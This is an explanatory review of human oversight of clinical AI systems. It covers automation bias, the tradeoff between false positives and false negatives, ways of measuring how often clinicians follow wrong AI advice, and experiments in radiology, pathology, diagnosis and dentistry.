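# Human oversight of clinical AI: automation bias, the choice between false positives and false negatives, and overcompensation for known bias

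## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of clinical AI means that a doctor, nurse or other health professional checks what a medical AI system produces for a patient. Such systems estimate a patient's risk of developing a dangerous infection, mark suspicious areas on scans, recommend treatments and draft letters. They all make mistakes, and hospitals and regulators rely on clinicians to catch those mistakes before they do harm. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

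Clinician oversight of an AI system is usually called human-in-the-loop oversight, meaning that a person reviews an AI output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more broadly, as the supervision of a system by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence how it runs or what effects it has. This definition also covers someone who halts a system mid-task or reverses its decision afterwards.

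The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's job as changing from decision-maker to reviewer. A doctor who used to make the diagnosis or write the letter now reads a proposed one and becomes the "final filter". How much the doctor can catch depends a good deal on what they are looking at.

### The outputs

A risk score is a software estimate, based on data from the patient's record, of the chance of a future event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The software may raise an alert when the score passes a set level. Scores are hard to check against one patient's outcome, because a patient with a 15% risk could either fall ill or stay well. A clinician may notice that the system has missed a relevant fact, such as a drug the patient took an hour ago, but can't tell just by looking at a score that it is somewhat too high.

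Clinicians have more to check image software against, because they can look at the scan themselves. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the software's tasks into segmentation (an outline around an organ or tumour), detection (a box around a suspected abnormality) and classification (a label such as benign or malignant). A radiologist can inspect the area inside a box and disagree. An abnormality with no box around it is harder to catch, because nothing draws the radiologist's attention to it.

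Some systems go further and recommend what to do. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) retells a well-known case from the 1990s, in which researchers built a model to decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. The model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die within 30 days, so it recommended sending them home. The pattern in the data was real, because people with chronic lung trouble sought care sooner and so died less often. But the advice was dangerous, and any experienced doctor would have objected. Oversight is about as easy here as it gets, because a doctor needs only ordinary medical knowledge to spot the mistake.

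AI-drafted text is harder to oversee. Language models now write visit notes from recorded conversations and draft replies to patients' messages. AHRQ cites evaluations in which the note-writing tools, called "ambient scribes", introduced errors into 70% of notes, and in which 7.1% of drafted replies posed a risk of severe harm. These rates are specific to the products and dates tested, but drafted text is generally hard to review because an invented sentence reads as fluently as a true one, and to spot a missing symptom the doctor has to remember that the patient mentioned it. People remember what they have written better than what they have only read, so, as AHRQ points out, a clinician who relies on a scribe may recall the visit less clearly.

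### Where the check sits in the work

Clinicians can see an AI system's output before, while or after reviewing the case themselves. The order matters because the output can act as an anchor. People then tend to seek confirmation of what they saw first, according to *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026).

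Radiologists call anyone who interprets a scan a reader, and they use the word for software too. When AI is a concurrent reader, its marks are on the screen while the radiologist interprets the images. When it is a second reader, the radiologist reads the scan unaided, then switches the AI on and looks again. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, most commercial algorithms had been validated for one of these two uses. The guide cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than second reading but performance was minimally poorer. A busy department will be tempted to accept that small loss in performance on each scan to save time.

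*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* explains that AI can also read first, leaving the radiologist to examine only the candidates it picks out. According to the European guide, no known product was licensed for clinical use in this way, but researchers in breast screening have tested similar designs. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes "gatekeeper" designs in which the AI clears very-low-risk mammograms with no human reading. Across the studies, it cleared between 20% and 70% of mammograms. Some designs also let the AI automatically recall women with the highest scores. By contrast, the triage software in the FDA's device list helps to prioritise time-sensitive cases, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and a tool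 that only reorders the queue still leaves every scan for a human to read.

In the most common arrangement in the breast-screening review, the AI replaced one of the two radiologists who would normally read each mammogram, and a human specialist settled any disagreement. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, which kept both human readers and added the AI after them. Neither those two nor the third reader who settled their disagreements could see the AI's output. If the humans had cleared a woman but the AI would have recalled her, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed her case again with the regions the AI had marked.

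In other workflows, the system acts unless someone stops it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use the term "human-on-the-loop" for workflows in which the tool starts an action without prior review and staff look at selected cases afterwards. One of their examples is a conversational system that makes routine contact with patients and passes some conversations to a clinician. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* describes a physical version, in which a robot helps to place a dental implant along a path the dentist has approved, while the dentist watches and can interrupt. Overseeing these systems takes more than checking a single recommendation. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* argues that the overseer may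 need to know what the system has already done, what it will do next and how to stop it.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. Its AI system flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones.

| | System flags | System does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Healthy | 990 false positives | 8,910 true negatives | 9,900 |
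| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a healthy person whom the system flags as ill, and a false negative is an ill person whom it does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who get a flag, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who do not get one, here 8,910 out of 9,900, also 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%.

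If the healthy outnumber the ill by 99 to 1, a system that correctly classifies 90% of each group will be wrong in eleven of every twelve flags. This is because a tenth of the healthy is a far larger group than nine tenths of the ill.

The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, therefore depends on how many of the people tested are ill. Petrick and colleagues at the FDA note that sensitivity and specificity do not change when only the share of ill people in the test set changes, which is why developers may add extra ill patients to make a study more efficient. Adding them raises the positive predictive value, however. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, the same system would flag 4,500 people correctly and 500 wrongly, so 90% of its flags would be right. A clinician who gets to know the system on such a test set and then uses it in screening will trust its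 flags far too much.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system in the example classifies 9,000 of 10,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but a program that never flags anybody would be 99% accurate. Fletcher and colleagues use the same proportions to warn that a model can reach 99% accuracy with a sensitivity of zero.

Most such systems produce a score and raise a flag only when the score exceeds the operating threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 80%. The hospital would then find 5 more ill people and flag 990 more healthy ones, and the share of correct flags would drop below 5%. Whether that is a good exchange is not a technical question, but there are practical limits. *From model failure to system harm* points out that a threshold that finds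 more cases can still make care worse if there are more referrals than specialists can handle and waiting times grow.

A system is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of patients scored at 10% have the condition. In the example, the 1,080 flagged people should have an average score of about 8%, because 90 of them are ill. If their average score is 40% instead, the system is badly calibrated, though it may still rank patients well and have the same sensitivity and specificity. Anyone who takes the 40% at face value will overestimate how likely these patients are to be ill.

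The table shows two very different tasks for the clinician. Among the 1,080 flagged people, she has to keep the 90 correct flags and dismiss the 990 false ones. Among the 8,920 others, she has to find the 10 cases the AI missed, one in 892, with no hint where to look. Concurrent and second-reader workflows leave her both tasks. If the AI acts as a gatekeeper and clears everyone it doesn't flag, she doesn't review those people and can't catch the 10 missed cases, however careful she is.

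### What it takes to catch an error

Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for successful oversight. Clinician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, the clinician in 80 and the pair in 85, the pair meets only the second criterion, because the clinician does better with the AI but the AI would have done better alone. Some physicians think this will become the normal situation. Medical Economics reports on an essay arguing that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone at a task, involving a physician tends to worsen outcomes. The essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on humans working with AI.

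A clinician's oversight adds something only if she can recognise the system's errors and judge the case independently of its output, has the time and information to do so, has the authority to override it, and learns afterwards who was right. Published lists overlap heavily with this one. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, time, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Sterz and colleagues give more abstract conditions, requiring the overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. They add that the first three together suffice for moral responsibility. If they are right, a clinician whom a hospital names as overseer but leaves without power or knowledge is badly placed to prevent harm, and it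 is doubtful that she deserves the blame for it.

A clinician can't always recognize when an AI system is wrong. A doctor can see what is wrong with sending home an asthmatic who has pneumonia, but she has much less to go on when a model flags a scan as cancer without giving a reason, as AHRQ describes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore requires the clinician to know how the system tends to fail and to be able to inspect the underlying clinical data.

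A clinician's judgment is independent if it would have been the same had the AI's output been different. The GEMINI readers were independent by design because they never saw the AI's opinion. Oversight also takes sustained attention, which is part of what Sterz and colleagues mean by self-control. Their example is a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A clinician who oversees a very reliable diagnostic system is in much the same position.

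Clinicians need time to review an AI system's flags. At ten minutes each, the 1,080 flags in the example take 180 hours to review, including 165 hours spent on healthy people. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that oversight that assumes a human is always available is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads.

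A clinician can have formal authority to overrule an AI system but find it too burdensome to use. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag requires no paperwork but could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and facing liability if the tool turns out to be right. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to make a difference, as with a stop button that does not work.

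Of the conditions for oversight, daily practice does least to support learning whether the clinician or the AI was right. A biopsy soon reveals a false positive, but when one of the 10 ill people without a flag goes home, the clinician who cleared her may never learn that she was ill. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm, and Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a useful model can seem to get worse for this reason. Records of clinicians' behaviour don't show who was right either. When doctors barely edit the AI's drafts, the drafts may be accurate or the doctors may not be reading them closely. In one study of software that extracts quality measures from hospital records, nearly half of the disagreements between AI and human reviewers were due to human error, which was found only because someone adjudicated the disagreements.

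Oversight can fail in three ways that are especially relevant here. One is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, which leads clinicians to adopt the system's errors. It undermines independent judgement even in clinicians who have the skill to recognise an error and the authority to reject it, and lack of time makes it worse.

A developer or hospital may also tune the system toward false positives or false negatives without justifying the choice. That violates the conditions of information and authority. A clinician who does not know which error the system is tuned toward cannot tell how much weight to give a flag or its absence. She can reject a single flag, but she usually cannot change the threshold.

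People who know about a bias may overcompensate, either by correcting too much or by correcting where the bias is absent. They fail to notice the new error because it looks like a correction, and without feedback on outcomes, nobody finds out how large the correction should have been.

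## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

The term automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots in highly automated cockpits, and with their colleagues they defined the bias as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so a biased pilot relies on the display instead of checking what the aircraft is doing. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes this definition and connects it with what Parasuraman and Riley called the misuse of automation, meaning too much reliance on it. According to *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, crews in a flight simulator were as subject to the bias as people who decided alone.

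In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. Most of the research showed that clinical decision support systems, software that advises clinicians about individual patients, improved performance overall. But the reviewers complained that people often failed to recognise the new errors that such systems introduce.

Human factors researchers had mostly attributed automation bias to multitasking, as when a pilot flies the aircraft while watching several instruments. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found the bias in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the automated answer was hard to verify. A doctor can look up a drug interaction in a minute, but to verify that a scan contains no tumour she has to read the whole scan herself, so the software saves her no work. Lyell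 and Coiera also noted that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition, which is a good reason to be cautious about the older rates.

### Commission and omission

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots.

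An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no flag. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study of doctors who read mammograms with computer prompts. When a mammogram was ambiguous and the computer had marked nothing, some doctors took the missing prompt as reassurance and did not invite the woman for further examination. Omission errors may be more common than the first kind of error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) reports that automation bias is said to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

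*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reported both omission and commission errors in one simulation. Across three versions of the task, wrong decision support increased omission errors by 25% to 33%, and the rate of commission errors was between 52% and 66%. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors. Neither task complexity nor interruptions made a difference, although Lyell and Coiera's review had linked the bias to cognitive load.

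### Complacency, anchoring, confirmation bias and aversion

Several other biases lead to similar mistakes. Hospitals need to know which one they are dealing with, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* recommends showing the AI output after the clinician has formed an opinion, to reduce automation bias. It also warns that advice shown this late is easier to reject without good reason.

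Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. For example, a radiologist whose software has found every lung nodule for six months might hurry through the scans it leaves unmarked. She has stopped watching for errors, rather than giving too much weight to a particular output. Challen and colleagues add that people are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors when they are doing several tasks at once and are at the end of a shift.

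Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgment toward the first piece of information seen, even when that information is irrelevant. For example, a pathologist who would have estimated that 20% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells might write down 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%. Anchoring does not require a machine, since a colleague's estimate could have the same effect.

Unlike automation bias, which can make a clinician abandon a correct opinion, confirmation bias starts with her own belief and lets her keep a wrong one. For example, if she already thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst and the AI also classifies it as benign, she may not look closely at its irregular edge. She would have looked if the AI had disagreed.

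Algorithm aversion means giving the system too little weight. A radiologist who saw the software mistake a rib for a nodule last week may dismiss this week's correct flag. Alert fatigue, in which staff ignore warnings after too many false ones, has a similar result. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest that the task indicates whether people will trust a system too much or too little. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model is often wrong. By that rule, clinicians would trust a nodule detector too much and a forecast of missed appointments too little. But the rule is based on which tasks researchers happened to study, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

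### Why clinicians defer

Following the system saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. This task was not clinical, but a prescribing experiment found much the same thing. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) recorded whether participants opened the drug references that would have shown a prescription to be unsafe. Fewer participants opened them when the decision support was wrong than when there was no decision support, and those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more of both kinds of error.

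Hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, but checking the output carefully uses up some of the time the tools were supposed to save. AHRQ points out that clinicians may review the output less carefully to save that time.

Attention also declines without a conscious decision to save effort. Health Education England warns that users become less critical once a system has been in successful routine use, particularly if failures are rare or go unreported, so people may supervise better software less carefully. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes conflicting evidence on whether experience protects against over-reliance. Reliance falls as clinicians become more experienced and more confident in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information.

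The remaining explanation is that the clinician may follow the system because it is usually right, which can be sensible when the system's accuracy is known. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the plausible but untested concern that clinicians will defer too much to language models because the models' prose sounds assured.

### When is it a mistake to defer?

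Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the clinician, working alone, is right in 80. Suppose also that each case has two possible answers and that the AI's errors are independent of the clinician's. Working alone, the clinician would have been wrong in 18 of the 90 cases the AI gets right, and right in 8 of the 10 it gets wrong.

If she follows the AI every time, she gives up those 8 right answers but avoids 18 wrong ones. Her errors fall from 20 to 10, and her patients are better off. An experimenter who looked only at the 10 cases with wrong advice would miss this improvement and correctly report that she had abandoned every correct judgment she had made in them. She and the AI disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those (69%), so she should follow it unless she knows something more about the case.

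A doctor often knows more about a case than the model's average accuracy. If the model rates a patient with pneumonia and asthma as low risk, she has grounds to reject that prediction, however accurate the model is on average. She also needs to know whether the model's 90% accuracy holds at her hospital and which errors make up the other 10%, because a system that makes fewer mistakes in total but misses more cancers may be the worse one to follow.

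De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people can use such extra knowledge outside medicine. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had evidence besides the score, because they had heard the call and could see the family's records. The errors were often small, which makes the result more impressive because small errors are hard to spot, but also less impressive because following the wrong scores would have done little harm.

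Deference is a mistake when the clinician has, or could easily get, evidence that the system is wrong in this case and doesn't use it. This is close to what Mosier and Skitka meant, since their definition concerns how people seek information. A clinician who blindly follows the system can therefore show automation bias even when its advice is right. If she follows wrong advice but nothing available to her pointed the other way, she has made an error without showing bias.

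Even when deferring to the AI is sensible, a clinician who always does so leaves it unchecked. Her patients may do better than they would with her alone, but they do no better than with the AI alone.

### One result, several rates

Most experiments count answers and do not record what evidence a clinician could have used. The rate they report depends heavily on how they count those answers.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases, again with two possible answers. Clinicians are right in 70 of them without the AI. With it, they change 22 right answers to wrong and 2 wrong answers to right, so they are right in 50.

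| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Loss of accuracy | 70% minus 50% | 20 points |
| Right answers overturned | 22 of 70 | 31% |
| Increase in wrong answers | from 30 to 50 | 67% |
| Overturned answers among all cases, if the AI is right in another 900 | 22 of 1,000 | 2% |

All five figures are correct. A vendor could advertise the 2% and a critic could publish the 67%.

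The 50% overstates the AI's effect, because clinicians would have got 28 of those 50 cases wrong without it. The 20-point loss is the most useful figure for a hospital that wants to know how much damage wrong advice does, but calculating it requires a comparison with unaided clinicians, which many experiments lack. It is also a net figure, so it would be zero if the clinicians had changed as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

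The 31% comes closest to isolating automation bias, since it counts only people who had the right answer and gave it up. Goddard and colleagues proposed counting these cases, which they call negative consultations. Finding them requires two judgments from the same clinician on the same case. Asking for the first judgment just before showing the AI output makes the clinician commit to an opinion she might never have formed in ordinary work. If researchers wait several weeks between the two judgments, some answers will change simply because people are inconsistent.

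*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of health care studies which found that wrong decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. This is a relative increase, not the share of cases in which clinicians followed bad advice. If clinicians get 30 cases in 100 wrong by themselves, they would get about 38 wrong with bad advice.

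### Is it really about automation?

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether it matters that advice comes from a machine. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, and every participant saw two wrong suggestions. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but some participants were told that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

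Radiologists performed 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. So if a hospital's survey finds that its radiologists are sceptical of AI, they may still be misled by its errors.

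The experiment had no unaided group, so we can't tell how much of the 40% comes from the benefit of good advice and how much from the harm of bad advice. Still, the result suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a general readiness to agree with advice. Gaube and colleagues think the suggested diagnosis may have anchored the physicians and led them to look for features that fitted it. In ordinary practice, doctors typically ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves, and can question the answer, while software may show its advice before they have begun.

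Each physician in the study by Gaube and colleagues saw two pieces of wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times and another 28% resisted the advice both times. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, luck alone would put about 25% in each group. The results are too close to this to support Gaube and colleagues' interpretation that some physicians are consistently susceptible. Among the other physicians, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis both times and 17% resisted both times, which suggests that they deferred to the advice more as a group.

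### Counting overturned answers in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues used the overturned-answer measure with a working AI model. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The percentage matters because genetic tests on a tumour need enough tumour DNA to be reliable. The participants first worked alone, then assessed the same images again at least two weeks later with the AI's prediction on screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

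An estimate counted as correct if it and the reference value fell on the same side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, a participant switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these assessments and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had found in other specialties.

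The 560 include every case in which the AI was right, so the 7% is the type of rate shown in the last row of the table. If the AI had been wrong in 140 assessments and the pathologists had first been right in 100 of those, the same 38 cases would give a rate of 38%. The pathologists also did not do a second round without the AI. Experts are known to disagree widely on this task, and some of the 67 changes would probably have happened without any AI.

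The AI did make the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean distance from the reference value fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But when the pathologists moved across the 25% line to the AI's side, the move was harmful more often than helpful.

To measure anchoring, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing 40% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 in the final estimate, compared with 0.55 for the participant's initial estimate.

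They call this a moderate anchoring effect, but it is less clear that it is a bias, since they also cite research showing that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well-intentioned and independent. If the true value for our pathologist's sample is 20%, averaging has moved her estimate across the 25% threshold, and she counts as a case of automation bias even though averaging was quite reasonable. Participants also moved toward the AI's prediction when it was worse than their own estimate, which is better evidence of a problem. They moved less in those cases, so they had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but not enough to ignore it.

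Participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images. With and without it, 19 out of 280 answers were overturned. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that participants relied more on the AI when hurried. The weight they gave its prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate index of reliance rose by a statistically significant amount. However, a pathologist's time pressure normally comes from the number of samples waiting, which is not much like a countdown.

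More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and confidence was higher on average with the AI than without it. More reassuringly, Gaube and colleagues found that physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. A clinician's doubts may therefore be worth acting on, but her confidence is weaker evidence that she is right if it came from the AI agreeing with her.

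## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

In the best-known experiment on this question, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They showed the radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

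Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did worse when the AI was wrong, falling from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These drops are very large, but Dratsch and colleagues, like Gaube and colleagues, did not collect unaided ratings, so part of the gap probably comes from correct suggestions raising accuracy. BI-RADS also requires fine distinctions, and a suggestion can easily sway a radiologist who is hesitating between two neighbouring categories.

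*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some of the scans, the software had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Experience seems to protect readers, as it did the pathologists in the previous section, but with only nine readers, a few steady individuals could account for the very experienced group's result.

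Jabbour and colleagues published a much larger study in *JAMA* in 2023, which also had an unaided baseline. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own, and a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also deliberately biased some models. One, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. With biased models, accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below the baseline, to about 62%.

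Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. With the accurate model, clinicians who saw heatmaps gained 4.4 points. With a biased model, heatmaps did not significantly help, even though they highlighted irrelevant features that should have revealed the fault, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what the heatmap shows. Someone who doesn't know that models can use age as a shortcut to a diagnosis may not see why colour on the ribs matters. The result is a problem for the FDA's call for developers to make a model's logic explainable so that clinicians can review it.

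### Physicians trained to be critical

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 registered doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that taught them to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

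Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

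The 14 points are an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. It was presumably larger among the physicians who read the wrong recommendations, since those who never opened them could not be misled. The course may still have helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it and physicians without it might have done worse.

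Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter will also do worse than one who reads a correct letter, but nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups received advice from the same source.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to give another group of physicians the same wrong text and say that a human colleague wrote it. If those physicians lost just as many points, the cause would be wrong information in general, whereas a smaller loss would mean that the AI label accounted for the difference. Gaube and colleagues made this comparison with chest X-rays, described in the previous section, and found that the label made no significant difference to accuracy. That result favours the reading of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu,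 although the experiment dates from 2021, before most physicians had used a fluent chatbot.

A group with no AI would show whether physicians with a partly wrong assistant do worse than physicians with none, which is a different question and matters more to a hospital. It would also show whether the written cases contained enough evidence for physicians to reach the right diagnosis unaided. The 90.5% figure doesn't show this, because those physicians had error-free advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a separate trial of language model access among 60 physicians with AI training, but a baseline from different physicians is a poor substitute for a third group in the same trial.

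The remedy depends on whether physicians are misled by AI in particular or would believe wrong information from any source, though the effect on the patient is the same. If they would believe any source, warning them about AI will do little, and it may be better to make the advice easier to check.

### Errors the system makes by itself

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an AI assistant that listened to consultations and kept a running list of possible diagnoses. They didn't plant any errors. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid health service each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The assistant produced a list every time, but the doctors could see it in only 140 of the 260 consultations.

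The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 aided consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (56.9%). Not all of these matches reflect deference, because some cases lead doctors and software to the same wrong diagnosis. In the other consultations, where the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of those (40.4%). After statistical adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the match rate by 17 percentage points, but this could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point decrease to a 36.8-point increase.

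In about two of every five cases where the assistant was wrong, doctors who could not see its suggestion made the same mistake. A doctor overseeing the assistant could not have corrected these errors, even if she had not deferred to it at all.

The assistant did more good than harm overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the right one was among them in 74.6% of aided consultations and 62.3% of unaided ones. Doctors could not look anything up in either condition, which probably exaggerates the assistant's benefit, and the study has an author from Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. With the assistant, doctors did 43.9 points better in the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points worse in the easiest quarter. Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers classed the cases. They counted a case as hard if unaided doctors had failed it, so a case could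 count as hard because a few unaided doctors were unlucky, and aided doctors could then look better on it even if the assistant had not helped them.

Software that marks tooth decay on X-rays can also both help and mislead dentists. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* describes a trial by Devlin and colleagues in which 23 dentists read the same 24 images with or without prompts. With prompts, sensitivity rose from 44.3% to 75.8%, but specificity fell from 96.3% to 85.4%, so false positives on healthy teeth rose from under 4% to almost 15%. The paper also describes a trial by Mertens and colleagues in which specificity did not change significantly, but dentists with AI chose invasive treatment more often.

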